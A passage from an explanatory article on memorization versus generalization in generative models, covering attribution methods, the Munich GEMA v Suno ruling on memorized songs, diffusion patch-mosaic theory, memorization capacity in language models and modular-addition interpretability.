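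GUDA trains a copy of the model to respond to images in the removed group as if they belonged with the images it keeps, while leaving its other responses the same. The group's influence is the drop in how probable the disputed image is under the new model:

influence of a group = score of the image under the full model − score under the model that has unlearned the group

The score is a lower bound on the logarithm of the image's probability, and it is much easier to calculate than the probability itself. On CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes, GUDA was about 100 times as fast as retraining. Murata and colleagues compared its results with models retrained without each group. GUDA identified the main contributing group more reliably than image similarity or gradient methods did.

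The test on artistic styles was less complete. Its comparison models started from an already trained version of Stable Diffusion, and the researchers left out a style only from the later training. The models therefore kept anything Stable Diffusion had learned about that style in its original training. An artist whose pictures were in the original data would get too low a score, even if GUDA matched the comparison models perfectly.

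### ARIA, and which part of the music

A single score for each song does not show whether the output took the song's rhythm, chords or sound. *ARIA* (Han, Panahi and Tatar, 2026) tries to find out by examining the songs that an attribution method ranks highest for an output, 300 of them in the main results. For audio, it measures how similar these songs are to each other in rhythm, harmony and timbre, and compares the results with those for random groups. If the songs are unusually similar in timbre but not in harmony, the method probably picked them for their sound.

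This is useful for understanding an attribution method, but it would not settle a lawsuit. ARIA compares the songs with each other, not with the disputed output. Courts also usually care most about melody, which ARIA covers only when the music is available as notes, because programs cannot yet reliably extract a tune from a full recording.

ARIA also detects methods that pick the same songs for every output. In one test on an audio generator, GradCos ranked the songs in nearly the same order whatever the output, which made it no more useful than an expert witness who named the same 300 songs in every case. It still seemed to do extremely well, with its top songs almost 30 standard deviations more alike in timbre than random groups. When Han and colleagues removed the pattern common to all outputs, the figure fell to about 8 standard deviations below the random average.

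Han and colleagues tested four such diagnostics on the piano benchmark, where retraining had already shown how good each method was. Lower numbers in the last four columns are supposed to mean a better method:

| Method | Agreement with retraining | Strongest common pattern | Next four patterns | Sameness across songs | Sameness across outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRAK | 0.318 | 0.047 | 0.067 | 0.0002 | 0.022 |
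| TracIn | 0.149 | 0.102 | 0.229 | 0.037 | 0.106 |
| GradCos | 0.112 | 0.137 | 0.241 | 0.038 | 0.123 |
| GradDot | 0.089 | 0.147 | 0.238 | 0.035 | 0.129 |

Han and colleagues say all four diagnostics rank the methods in the same order as retraining, but in their own figures only two do, the strongest common pattern and the sameness across outputs. The other two put GradDot ahead of GradCos, and one of them also puts GradDot ahead of TracIn. Four methods are also very few for this kind of test, since a random order would match one time in 24. They also overstate their results when they call the rankings of the three weaker methods largely independent of the output. Those rankings have an average correlation of only 0.11 to 0.13 between outputs, compared with 0.997 for GradCos in the audio test.

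The diagnostics can therefore show that a method has failed completely, but not that a method with good scores has found the real source. Retraining the audio generator was too expensive, so nobody knows which songs influenced its outputs. Han and colleagues leave the causal influence of individual songs to future work and suggest studying it with artificial data, where researchers would know in advance what each output should depend on.

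## A case worked through: six songs and the music generator Suno

Suno is an American music generator that turns a written request into a finished recording with vocals. In January 2025 GEMA, the German society that licenses music for composers and publishers, sued the company over six well-known songs. The Munich Regional Court I (2026) ruled largely in GEMA's favor on July 31, finding that two versions of Suno's model had memorized all six. Nobody disputed that the model had access to the songs, and the prompts are on record, so the main question was what could be inferred from the outputs.

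### What GEMA typed in

Suno had taken the songs from YouTube by getting around a measure that hinders downloading, and had included them in a training set of millions of recordings. It paired each recording with details such as the title, genre and lyrics, so the model could learn which words went with which music.

GEMA's staff and lawyers gave Suno versions 3.5 and 4 the original lyrics, the title and a style. They specified no melody, chords, rhythm or arrangement, and they entered the same prompt for a song repeatedly. Suno makes two recordings per prompt, so the 338 prompts should have produced 676 recordings.

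| Song | Style entered | Prompts | Recordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Atemlos durch die Nacht" | Schlager (German pop) | 176 | 352 |
| "Big in Japan" | 80s, synth pop, male voices | 124 | 248 |
| "Daddy Cool" | 70s, disco, electronic, soul, funk | 14 | 28 |
| "Forever Young" | 80s, synth pop, male voices | 12 | 24 |
| "Rasputin" | Disco, late 70s | 8 | 16 |
| "Mambo No. 5" (refrain only) | Latino pop | 4 | 8 |

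GEMA submitted one recording per song to the court, choosing the one that it thought showed the infringement most clearly.

### How the court compared the songs

The judges played the originals and the six outputs in the courtroom. They also read scores that showed the two versions one above the other. Most of the scores came from a report by GEMA's private expert, and Suno's side had transcribed only a few passages differently. The judges refused to appoint their own expert to decide whether the songs were recognizable, because the test was what an average listener would hear and they counted themselves as average listeners.

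The Munich court first identified what was original in each song. Suno argued that none of the six deserved protection and cited earlier music. For "Forever Young", it cited Pachelbel's Canon and Cat Stevens's "Wild World", but the judges heard no relevant similarity to either. Suno's own expert had found at least a little originality in parts of five of the songs.

They then looked for the original parts in the outputs. "Forever Young" was probably the closest match. According to the court, the output's melody differed from the original by one decorative note in the verse and another in the chorus, and the chorus paused in the same places. In "Big in Japan", the verse melody matched almost note for note, and the chorus ended with the same unusual triplet. The output for "Atemlos" had the original's key and tempo and a nearly identical chorus melody. It also ended the chorus phrase on a minor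 chord, where a Schlager song would normally return to the major. The output for "Mambo No. 5" kept the refrain's short repeated motif and its bass alternating between two notes, although some notes were a semitone off.

The other two matches were looser. In "Daddy Cool", the output kept the question and answer between verse and chorus but simplified the bass riff and changed the string parts. The chorus of "Rasputin" had the original's rhythm but a partly different melody, which the court compared to a lower harmony part. Part of the verse of "Rasputin" clearly resembles the Turkish folk song "Kâtibim", so a model could have learned that part from recordings of "Kâtibim". The court replied that the folk song has no such chorus and that the output combined verse and chorus just as "Rasputin" does.

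### From a recognizable song to a memorized one

The court's reasoning comes down to six steps:

1. The six songs were in the training data.
2. The prompts supplied lyrics, a title and a style, but no music.
3. Lyrics and style do not determine the music, least of all the melody.
4. The outputs recognizably contain original parts of the songs.
5. The likeness is too long and detailed to be a coincidence.
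6. Suno offered no other plausible explanation, so the music must have come from the model.

The court used "memorized" more loosely than Cooper and Grimmelmann, who require a near-exact copy. It required only that the model had kept some of a song's content in addition to general patterns. This kind of model can't be expected to store an exact copy, because its training is designed to discard fine detail in the audio. The court compared what remains to an MP3 file, which also lacks some of the original detail but still counts as a copy.

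The judges ruled out coincidence based on the length and complexity of the songs, the extent of the match and the openness of the prompts. They added that Suno had not attributed the match to chance. They did not estimate how often such a match would occur by chance.

Much of the rest of the ruling depended on this finding. German law lets developers copy works for automated analysis, but the court held that retaining a song in the model goes beyond analysis. It also applied American law to the training, which took place in the United States, and rejected Suno's fair use defense. Two American judges had accepted that defense for training language models on books, but nobody in those cases had shown that the models produced anything substantially similar to the books.

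Suno replied that its model holds only patterns and lacks the space to store even 1 percent of the training data. It also asked why the model would have kept these six songs in particular. The court answered that only the six mattered, which is right, since a model that cannot store most of its training data can still store six songs. A likely reason for these six is that they are hits. Suno itself said that its training data can contain several versions of a song, which strengthens the connection between the song's lyrics and its music. It added that a prompt containing rare details of this kind leads to music with largely similar properties, which comes close to describing memorization.

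The court gave a weaker answer to Suno's objection that one output cannot reveal what a model contains. It said that it didn't matter that GEMA had submitted only one output per song, because the core of the model always performs the same calculation on the same input. But that calculation only gives the probabilities of different continuations, and the system then picks among them at random. A program that has memorized nothing and makes every melody equally likely also performs the same calculation each time. The evidence has to show how probable the song is, which a single chosen output doesn't do.

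### What the lyrics settle in advance

Suno mainly argued that the prompts caused its outputs to resemble the songs, because the number of syllables and the pattern of stresses necessarily shape a song's rhythm and the outline of its melody.

A songwriter setting the invented line "The ferry leaves the harbor in the morning" in four-four time will probably put "fer", "leaves", "har" and "morn" on strong beats, fit the other syllables between them and pause at the end. Two songwriters who have never met could easily give the line almost the same rhythm. But they would still have to choose the pitches, because the melody can move up or down to a stressed syllable, by a step or a leap.

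The court was therefore right about melody, but it seems to have underestimated how much lyrics affect rhythm. It accepted that words influence the length and placement of notes, but denied that they impose a rhythmic structure. Lyrics also indicate a song's form, since a chorus usually gets the same tune each time its words return. The judges still counted the order of sections in "Atemlos" as part of the likeness.

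The prompt supplied some of the rhythm, so a rhythmic match is weaker evidence than usual here, and the comparison has to depend mostly on the pitches. This hardly affects "Forever Young", where nearly all the pitches matched, but it weakens the case for the chorus of "Rasputin".

GEMA or Suno could have measured the effect by repeating the prompts with new lyrics in the same meter. The new lyrics would keep the stress pattern and the number of syllables in each line, but use different sounds and a different title. If they produced unrelated tunes, meter and style could not explain the original matches. The model would have to be responding to the particular words or title, and it could have learned to link those to the tune only in training. If the new lyrics produced the same tune, the result would be ambiguous, because the meter might lead to that tune naturally or might cause the model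 to reproduce a song it had stored.

The closest study to this test that the court cites is *Bob's Confetti* (2025), by Roh, Novack and colleagues. They replaced songs' lyrics with nonsense that had a similar sound, rhyme and cadence, and Suno was especially good at producing music close to the original songs. The model evidently did not need the exact words. But the nonsense kept both the rhythm and the sounds of the lyrics, so we can't tell from the study whether the rhythm constrained the music or similar sounds triggered a memory of it.

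### The best of 352

Before the judgment was public, the forensic musicologist McBrearty (2026) raised three suspicions in *The GEMA v Suno Verdict dropped today. So many questions*. GEMA might have hinted at the tunes in the style box, repeatedly refined its prompts, or picked a lucky result from a large number of outputs. McBrearty called the combination "Humble steering, large sample, hard filter". The judgment largely resolves the first two suspicions, because the styles were general and the prompts for each song were identical, but it does not resolve the third.

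The Munich court reasoned that repeating a prompt does not steer the model, since every attempt draws on the same probabilities. That is true, but choosing the closest of many attempts changes what the judges get to hear. If each recording has a probability p of matching by accident, the chance of at least one accidental match in n recordings is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Suppose a loose likeness turns up by accident in 1 recording out of 100. Someone who makes 8 recordings, as GEMA did for "Mambo No. 5", has about an 8 percent chance of getting at least one. With the 352 recordings for "Atemlos", the chance is 97 percent. If all twelve major keys were equally likely, about 29 of the 352 would match the song's key by accident, so the matching key is little evidence of copying once somebody has picked the closest recording.

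A long melody is much harder to match by accident. Suppose that the verse of "Forever Young" is so repetitive that only 12 of its notes can vary independently, with about five choices for each. An accidental match would then happen once in about 244 million recordings, and the chance of finding one among 24 would be about 1 in 10 million. If the style and the stresses left only two plausible choices per note, the chance would rise to about 0.6 percent among 24 recordings and about 8 percent among 352. These figures are guesses, and nobody in the case measured the true rate.

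McBrearty also argues that someone who had memorized a song would not need 176 attempts to reproduce it, or even four. But GEMA said that the other attempts had also infringed, and that it had picked the clearest example. Even one success in 352 could be good evidence of memorization, because it would be almost 700,000 times the accidental rate of 1 in 244 million.

GEMA lost one of its claims because it never gave the court the other recordings of the six songs. German law gives composers the right to control whether a work is made available to the public at times the listener chooses. The court held that GEMA had not proved a violation of this right, because a user who may need 176 attempts cannot call up the song at will. The loss made little practical difference, since GEMA won the same ban under a broader right of communication to the public.

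The missing recordings matter more as evidence. If 200 of the 352 recordings of "Atemlos" had the original chorus, we would hardly need to calculate how often a match occurs by chance, but if only one did, that rate would be crucial. A researcher would have scored all 676 recordings with a measure chosen in advance and reported every score. Suno stores finished recordings on its servers, so it could presumably have provided the missing ones too.

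GEMA also selected which songs to sue over. It had sent Suno 3,779 prompts, and the court dismissed the 3,441 that did not concern the six songs as irrelevant. McBrearty noticed that GEMA's website shows comparisons for nine songs, including three that it did not sue over. The usual correction for many comparisons should therefore cover every prompt, not just the 338. This would make little difference to a match as improbable as 1 in 244 million, but it could make a looser match unconvincing.

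### Songs the model could not have known

The most informative control would be to repeat the exercise with songs that were not in the model's training data. A researcher would take songs first released after Suno had finished collecting data for versions 3.5 and 4, and enter their lyrics, titles and styles. For each song in the case, the researcher would generate the same number of recordings of a new song and choose the one closest to that new song. Any resemblance would be due to the lyrics, the style and chance.

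If the best of 352 attempts at an unknown Schlager song came as close to it as the output for "Atemlos" came to the original, the evidence for "Atemlos" would no longer hold. If none came close, Suno could no longer attribute the resemblance to the prompts or to the selection of the best output. The unknown songs would have to be about as conventional as the originals, and preferably unpublished, so that no copy could already be in the training data.

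Suno was in a better position than GEMA to run such tests. Because it had access to the model, it could also have calculated the probability of the original melodies given the lyrics and compared the results with those for unknown songs. The Munich court mentions measures of a model's certainty as one way to detect memorization, but did not need them to reach its decision. The court criticized Suno's expert report on the technology for lacking supporting facts. The absence of any such test counts somewhat against Suno, although a company may have other reasons for keeping its model away from an opponent.

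### Listeners who knew the answer

The judges knew which recording was the original and which song they were supposed to recognize. The outputs also contained the original lyrics. GEMA was not claiming rights in the lyrics, but a listener who hears the words of "Forever Young" over an 80s synthesizer will think of that song almost regardless of the tune. According to an account of the hearing that McBrearty cites, Suno's lawyers wanted to compare the works as plain piano versions. McBrearty considers this a good objection, and it fits Lund's earlier finding that people judge the same melodies differently when the arrangement changes.

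A researcher could run a blind test by playing the melodies on a piano, without words, to people who know the six songs. The researcher would mix the submitted outputs with GEMA's other recordings and recordings of unknown songs, then ask the listeners to name each tune. The scores already partly guard against the effect of the words, especially since the two sides' transcriptions mostly agreed.

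McBrearty studied GEMA's published scores for three of the songs and found them "closer than mere shared vocabulary and style comfortably explains". Many of the shared phrases are commonplace, but it is unusual for a long series of them to appear in the same order. McBrearty found the harmony less convincing as evidence of copying. In "Forever Young", the output has a G chord where the original has A minor, and in the chorus of "Daddy Cool", it has the more usual C7 instead of C minor. To McBrearty, these changes suggest that the model generated the expected chord rather than reproducing the original one.

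They could also mean that the model memorized the melody and filled in common chords, as people often do when they play a half-remembered song. The output for "Atemlos" kept the minor-chord ending, which suggests that the model sometimes memorized the chords too. McBrearty also points out that musicians cover these songs so often that a session player who has never heard the original may know its riffs. This matters less for a model, because GEMA claimed rights in the compositions, not in particular recordings, and a model that learned a composition from covers has still learned it.

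The court was probably right about "Forever Young" and "Big in Japan", where long stretches of melody match and the lyrics cannot explain the pitches. It was probably right about "Atemlos" too, despite the 352 recordings. Suno produced a match for "Mambo No. 5" within 8 recordings, which McBrearty thinks should worry the company, but the refrain is one short motif with a few variations, so there was less to match. The case is much weaker for "Daddy Cool" and "Rasputin" because the controls are missing. A judge has to be convinced but does not have to meet a scientist's standard. Even so, this court treated six matches of very different quality as equally strong evidence.

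### Two other rulings and the appeals

The same court had already ruled for GEMA against OpenAI in November 2025. GEMA's *Court rules in favour of music creators* reports that the court found OpenAI was storing and reproducing song lyrics by GEMA's members without a license. The reasoning about copies inside a model was similar. After the March hearing in the Suno case, the law firm Härting predicted in *first day of hearings in the legal dispute gema vs suno inc* that the same standards would probably favor the rights holders again. Lyrics are easier evidence than music, though, because a court can compare two texts word for word without a musicologist.

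The Munich ruling directly contradicts an English ruling, *Getty v. Stability AI*, on whether a model copies the works it trained on, according to The Freelance's *German court finds ‘AI’ outfit liable for copyright* (2026). In the English case, the picture agency Getty sued the company behind the image generator Stable Diffusion. Getty's case also failed in part because of where the relevant acts took place. The Munich court avoided that problem by using a German rule that lets collecting societies bring claims over several infringements together.

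The two courts may agree about how the technology behaves, because one model may retain six songs while another retains none of the pictures at issue. They disagree about the law if the English ruling means that a model's parameters can never amount to a copy. Evidence about outputs could settle whether a given model has memorized a work, but not whether parameters can legally count as a copy.

Neither Munich ruling was final when the court issued it. OpenAI has appealed to the Munich Higher Regional Court, and the OpenAI ruling was still under appeal on August 19, according to Simmons & Simmons' *GEMA v Suno AI* (2026). Suno said on the day it lost that it was considering an appeal (Music Business Worldwide, *Suno loses copyright infringement lawsuit brought by GEMA in Germany*). In *Munich Regional Court Finds Unlicensed AI Music Training Infringing*, the law firm Morrison Foerster expects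 any appeal to focus on the finding that repeating a prompt does not steer the output. That finding is correct, though limited, so Suno would do better to challenge the selection of one recording from as many as 352.

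## Telling a splice of many sources from a learned rule

The Munich court compared each of Suno's outputs with one song. That works when most of an output comes from one source, but a splice of forty equal fragments would match each source for only 2.5 percent of the splice's length, far below any sensible cutoff. An exact search would miss any fragments the generator had altered, and a search loose enough to allow for blending would find matches between almost any two pieces.

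An output far from every training example could therefore be either a splice or the product of a learned rule. Knowing what pure splicing would produce helps to tell the two apart. Researchers have worked this out in detail for one kind of image generator.

### Why perfect training would only copy

At each step of removing noise, a diffusion model calculates in which direction to change every pixel. It learns this from training images with noise added. *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models* (Kamb and Ganguli, 2024) begins with the puzzle that, for a finite set of training images, there is an exact best answer for how to change each pixel, and a model that always gave it could produce only its training images.

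The best answer is an average of the training images, each weighted by the probability that the noisy picture started out as that image. The picture moves toward this average. Once it is slightly closer to one image than to the others, that image gets more weight, which brings the picture closer still. By the end, one image has all the weight and the picture has become a copy of it. A diffusion model can therefore produce original images only by falling short of its training objective.

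### Mosaics of training patches

Kamb and Ganguli attribute the failure to two restrictions in convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters all over an image. The first, locality, means the direction for each pixel depends only on a patch around it. The second, equivariance, means the network treats a patch the same way wherever it is. According to Quanta Magazine, researchers had long regarded both as technical limitations unrelated to creativity.

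With these restrictions, the best answer changes to:

direction for a pixel = Σ W(p) × (√a × c(p) − v) ÷ (1 − a)

W(p) = exp(−‖y − √a × p‖² ÷ (2 × (1 − a))) ÷ the sum of the same expression over all training patches

Here v is the pixel's current value and y is the noisy patch around it. The sum covers every patch p at every position in every training image, and c(p) is the value of the patch's central pixel. The number a rises from 0 for pure noise to 1 for a clean picture. Each pixel's value moves toward the values of the central pixels in the training patches that most resemble its current surroundings. Replacing the patches with whole training images gives the calculation that can only copy.

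Distant pixels can now come from patches of different training images. Kamb and Ganguli prove that if the process converges, every pixel in the final image equals the central pixel of the training patch that best matches that pixel's surroundings. They call the result a patch mosaic.

Their simplest example has two training images, one all black and one all white, and patches of three by three pixels. The closest training patch is then simply the color of the majority, so each pixel must have the same color as most of the nine pixels in its patch. Two small pictures show what this allows:

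| Row | Allowed | Not allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | □□□□□□ | □□□□□□ |
| 2 | □□■■□□ | □■■■■□ |
| 3 | □■■■■□ | □■■■■□ |
| 4 | □■■■■□ | □■■■■□ |
| 5 | □□■■□□ | □■■■■□ |
| 6 | □□□□□□ | □□□□□□ |

The square fails at its corners because the patch around a corner pixel contains four black pixels and five white ones, so the pixel would have to be white. Cutting off the corners fixes this, because every black pixel then has at least four black neighbors.

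Even two blank training images, one black and one white, allow a huge number of mosaics. A 60 by 60 pixel picture fits 100 of these small squares, each either empty or containing the black blob, so there are already 2¹⁰⁰ possible pictures, or about 10³⁰. Black and white stripes three pixels wide are allowed too. A striped picture matches each training image on only half its pixels, as random dots would. It would therefore look completely new if compared with each training image in turn, even though a mechanical rule took every pixel from one of the two.

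### How well the mosaics match real outputs

Kamb and Ganguli ran their equation and the trained networks from the same starting noise, then compared the finished pictures. The table shows the median r², the share of variation in pixel values that the equation's prediction accounts for, for each of two convolutional network designs.

| Training images | ResNet | UNet |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 0.94 | 0.89 |
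| Clothing (FashionMNIST) | 0.90 | 0.93 |
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Faces (CelebA) | 0.96 | 0.90 |

These predictions are of individual pictures, so they are much better evidence than a match in average statistics. They depend partly on the networks, because Kamb and Ganguli measured how large a patch the networks respond to at each stage and used those sizes. For the UNet's faces, they also had to drop equivariance and take each patch from the same position in the training images. That network can detect a pixel's position, which is useful when the eyes are always in the same place.

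The theory even reproduces the networks' mistakes, such as trousers with three legs. Late in the process the patches are less than about five pixels wide, so parts of the picture farther apart than that develop into legs regardless of how many legs there already are.

The mosaic theory does less well on models with attention, a mechanism that lets each part of a picture respond to distant parts. On 100 pictures from one such model, the median r² was 0.77. The calculation that can only copy scored 0.48 on the same pictures, so a theory can be quite wrong about how a model works and still account for about half the variation. The mosaic theory also doesn't explain why, in the largest group of outputs, the model seemed to form a coherent object from the predicted mosaic, for instance by separating a foreground from a smoother background.

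Hunt, Kamb and Ganguli (2026), in *An exact information theory of generalization phase transitions in Bayesian diffusion models*, found that models with attention produce mosaics early in training. Agreement with the local theory peaked at an r² of about 0.9 after 10 to 30 passes through the training data, then slowly declined. They also worked out when a restricted view is enough for copying. Picking out one of 50,000 images takes log₂ 50,000, or about 15.6, bits. If a noisy patch carries more information than that about the image it came from, the image can be identified and the result is copied from it. If the patch carries less, many images remain possible and the result is a blend.

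Researchers disagree about where locality comes from. *Locality in Image Diffusion Models Emerges from Data Statistics* presents evidence that it comes from the training images rather than from the network's design. In most photographs, nearby pixels are much more strongly correlated than distant ones. *Geometry and Stochastic Analysis of Flow and Diffusion Models* (2026), a survey, describes two supporting findings. The best linear method for removing noise, which depends only on how pixels vary together, has the same sensitivities as trained networks. These are local for natural photographs but not for aligned faces. Imperceptible edits to the training images also change which pixels a network responds to.

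But the data can't be the whole explanation either. *Diffusion Models, Denoiser Architecture and Creativity* (2026) reports that models trained on the same 1,000 faces produced clearly different pictures when they differed only in their number of channels or in how they treated the edges of an image. The survey says the most accurate equation so far combines Kamb and Ganguli's with locality calculated from the data, which suggests that both sides are partly right.

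A model probably can't generate a whole picture from local patches alone. *Local Diffusion Models and Phases of Data Distributions* (2025) reports a short interval in the middle of the process when a local method must fail and the model needs information from the whole picture.

For text, the question is mostly open. Bechara, Neogi and colleagues (2026), in *A Boltzmann Kernel for Discrete Diffusion*, extended the patch theory to models that work with tokens, but they tested it on pictures converted to a few discrete values. With eight values per pixel, the theory's most likely value matched the trained network's 92 percent of the time for patches three pixels wide, and 82 percent for patches seven pixels wide. Larger patches are a harder test because fewer of them have a close match in the training data. In one variant, where the model fills in hidden pixels, the exact theory gives no answer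 when no training patch fits the visible pixels. Trained networks still fill in the hidden pixels, so they are doing something looser than looking up patches. Bechara and colleagues leave attention, which nearly all large language models use, to future work.

### Why models generalize before they memorize

Many image generators are large enough to store their training images, and will eventually do so if training goes on long enough. Developers usually stop well before that. Bonnaire, Urfin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize*, measured how much time there is. They trained a network with 4 million parameters on between 128 and 32,768 small gray pictures of faces. Its pictures became good after about 100,000 training steps, however many faces it had. Copies of training faces appeared much later, at a time that grew in proportion to the number of faces:

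steps before copying begins ≈ 300 × number of training images

With 1,000 training faces, copying begins after about 300,000 steps, and with 10,000, after about 3 million. With fewer than about 330, it begins before the generated pictures are any good. Larger networks produce good pictures and begin copying sooner, both by the same proportion. Above a certain number of training images, which varies by network, a network is too small to store them however long it trains.

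Favero, Sclocchi and Wyart (2025), in *Bigger Isn't Always Memorizing*, found the same proportionality in much larger image models, with about 500 million parameters, and in a text model with 165 million. After 262,144 training steps, the image models trained on the smaller sets produced only copies, but just 1 percent of outputs were copies for the model trained on the largest set, which had 16,384 images. Stopping that model's training just before memorization began gave good pictures and no copies.

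Larger training sets delay copying even when the model sees each image equally often. Both teams showed this by using every training image in every step, so that each image was repeated the same number of times after a given number of steps, whatever the size of the set. Favero and colleagues attribute the delay to each image's smaller weight in a larger set. All the images contribute to learning what they have in common, so the model learns it equally fast from a thousand images or a million. Only the image itself contributes to the correction needed to reproduce it, and its share of the training signal is 1 divided by the number of images.

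If that is right, an image that occurs a hundred times in the training data should be memorized roughly a hundred times sooner. This is an extrapolation, not a measured result, but it would help explain why Suno's model retained hit songs.

Neither team's results show that the early outputs follow a general rule. Both teams count a picture as a copy if its distance to the nearest training image is less than a third of its distance to the second nearest. A mosaic of training images easily avoids being counted as a copy under this test. So would a perfect copy of an image that appears twice in the training data, because the two nearest images would be equally close. Pham detected stored blends by comparing the outputs with each other as well as with the training images.

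### How many bits a language model stores

A model's storage space also limits how much of its output can be recitation. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, measured that space in language models and tried to separate stored examples from general knowledge. Like Scheffler and colleagues, they measure how much shorter a description becomes, in this case when the model's predictions help to write the text down:

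bits needed = −log₂ (probability the model gives the text)

They compare the model with a reference model that stands in for general knowledge of the language:

memorized bits = bits needed with the reference model − bits needed with whichever of the two models predicts the text better

If a lyric takes 200 bits to encode with the reference model and 150 with the model under test, the model under test has memorized 50 bits of it. Morris and colleagues give the example of a training text that contains the question "What is 2¹⁰⁰?" and its 31-digit answer. A model that can do the arithmetic predicts the digits without having stored them. If the reference model can also do the arithmetic, the memorized amount is close to zero.

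To find the total capacity, they trained small models on random strings, which contain nothing general to learn. Each string had 64 tokens. Each token was drawn from 2,048 possibilities and so took 11 bits to store, which makes 704 bits per string. As the number of strings grew, the amount stored rose and then leveled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. A model with a million parameters can therefore hold about 5,100 such strings. Doubling the numerical precision of the parameters raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits, so most of the extra precision was not used for storage.

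Models trained on real text stored individual examples until they ran out of capacity. With more data than they could store, they stored less about each example and got better at predicting new text. One explanation Morris and colleagues mention is that a model with no room left for separate examples has to use what the examples share.

The estimate limits how much a large model can memorize. At 3.6 bits per parameter, a model with 8 billion parameters holds about 29 billion bits, or about 0.002 bits for each of 15 trillion training tokens, so it can't have memorized most of what it trained on. But the storage need not be spread evenly, and a few hundred bits would be enough for a verse.

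They also found that, with large training sets free of duplicates, the models completed training texts from the first 32 tokens about as often as unseen texts. When a model is tested by giving it the start of a text, a correct completion is therefore evidence of memorization only if the model does worse on comparable unseen texts.

The separation depends on the reference model, though. For real text, Morris and colleagues used reference models trained on a larger collection that included the same examples. Anything the reference model had memorized would count as general knowledge. Stock phrases that both models had learned from thousands of sources would too, so a splice of such phrases would contain hardly any memorized bits.

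### Combinations left out of training

A learned rule should work on combinations missing from the training data. To test this, a researcher leaves some combinations of features out of training and checks whether the model can produce them. Okawa, Lubana and colleagues did this in *Compositional Abilities Emerge Multiplicatively* (2023), using labeled pictures of simple geometric objects that varied in shape, color and size. Each feature had two options, which made eight combinations, and the models trained on four. They learned to draw the other four, and the one that differed most from the training pictures was the last they learned.

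The ability seemed to appear suddenly because a picture is right only if all three features are right, so steady progress on each feature can look like a jump in the share of correct pictures. If the model gets each feature right half the time, independently, it gets all three right in 12.5 percent of pictures. At 90 percent per feature, the figure is 73 percent.

The choice of combination matters because a model that only splices training patches can pass an easy test. It could produce a dog on the left and a red ball on the right by joining patches from two pictures, even if the two never appeared together in training. A blue triangle is harder if the training pictures contain only red triangles and blue circles. No training patch has a blue corner, so splicing would probably turn the corner red or round it off. A sharp blue corner is evidence that the model can vary color and shape separately.

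Favero and colleagues ran a test in which we can calculate how well splicing would do. They trained a diffusion model on strings of eight symbols from an artificial grammar. A hidden symbol at the top expands into two symbols, each of those into two more, and each of those into two visible ones. Each level has 16 possible symbols, and each hidden symbol has four possible expansions, which allows 262,144 valid strings. The largest training set had 16,384 of them, or one in sixteen.

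Only 1,024 half-strings are valid, and nearly all of them would occur in a training set of that size. A program could therefore make new strings by joining the first half of one training string to the second half of another. But the grammar allows only a quarter of the possible pairs, so about 75 percent of the splices would be invalid. The trained model's error rate fell below 15 percent before it began copying. It can't have learned the permitted pairs one by one, since fifteen out of sixteen were missing from its training data. It must have learned a rule for which halves are interchangeable.

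With only 256 training strings, the model produced valid strings only when it copied them from the training set. In a deeper grammar with five levels, a model trained on 1,024 strings learned the rules that govern neighboring symbols but never the ones that govern the whole string, so its outputs were locally consistent but invalid as a whole.

Artificial data make such tests clean because the researcher knows exactly what is missing. Nobody can easily tell what is missing from the training data of a large commercial model, which is one of the difficulties with benchmarks (see "Judging whether a correct answer shows a general ability").

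### Looking inside: modular addition

Sometimes researchers can find the rule in the network itself. The best-known example is modular addition, in which numbers wrap around as they do on a clock, so five hours after nine o'clock is two o'clock. *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) examined a very small network, built like a language model, that had learned to add on a clock with 113 hours. The network trained on 30 percent of the 12,769 possible sums. At first it got the training sums right and nearly all the others wrong. Much later in training, it began to get the others right too.

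A network that had only stored a table would have nothing to offer for a missing sum. This one turned each number into an angle and added the angles. The steps are easier to follow on a clock with 12 hours, where each hour is 30 degrees:

1. Turn 9 into 270 degrees and 5 into 150 degrees, storing the cosine and sine of each angle.
2. Combine them with the school formula cos(A + B) = cos A × cos B − sin A × sin B, and the matching one for the sine. The result describes 420 degrees, which is the same as 60.
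3. Score each possible answer c by the cosine of the difference between 60 degrees and c's own angle. The score is highest for 2, whose angle is 60 degrees.

The neighboring answers score almost as high, so the network does the same calculation at several speeds and adds the scores. At the second speed in this example, each hour is 150 degrees.

| Possible answer | Score at 30° per hour | Score at 150° per hour | Total |
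|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (correct) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 1 or 3 | 0.87 | −0.87 | 0.00 |
| 0 or 4 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 8 | −1.00 | −1.00 | −2.00 |

Nanda and colleagues found these cosines and sines in the network's parameters and internal activity, then tested whether the network depended on them. Removing the few speeds it used ruined its answers, while removing the others did no harm. This is better evidence of a rule than a high score on unseen sums, because the same calculation applies to every pair of numbers and contains no entry for any particular pair.

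The diffusion models went in the opposite order, learning general structure first and copying later. A model that is memorizing at one point in training may therefore still learn the rule, and one that generalizes early may later stop doing so.

Inspection works well here because the task is tiny and mathematicians already knew what a correct method could look like. For a model that writes songs or proofs, researchers can rarely specify the rule to look for, let alone show that nothing else contributed to the output.

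### Does a correct mosaic count as generalization?

Suppose a convolutional model draws a convincing pair of trousers with two legs, and every pixel follows from the patch equation. There is a good case for calling this generalization. The picture is new, and it works because of structure that many training images share, such as how cloth meets a background. It also doesn't depend on any one image. When Hunt and colleagues applied their local equation to two non-overlapping sets of images, it produced nearly the same pictures from both, as the trained networks did. Favero's doctoral thesis, *The Physics of Data and Tasks* (2025), similarly treats assembling learned features into new wholes as the way generative models learn to generalize and become creative.

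The argument against counting a mosaic as generalization is that the calculation includes nothing about trousers. Each patch covers only a few pixels, but the number of legs depends on the whole picture, so a model that drew two legs this time may draw three the next. The picture is correct, but the model did not use a general rule for the number of legs to produce it. On this view, a mosaic is a splice with very small pieces and joins that are hard to see.

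Each answer is right about a different claim. The model has generalized about edges and textures, since it produces plausible ones in arrangements it never trained on, but it has not generalized about the number of legs. The split-data experiment also can't show whether a model has learned a rule or only recombines training examples, because the two sets of images agree even when they are pure mosaics.

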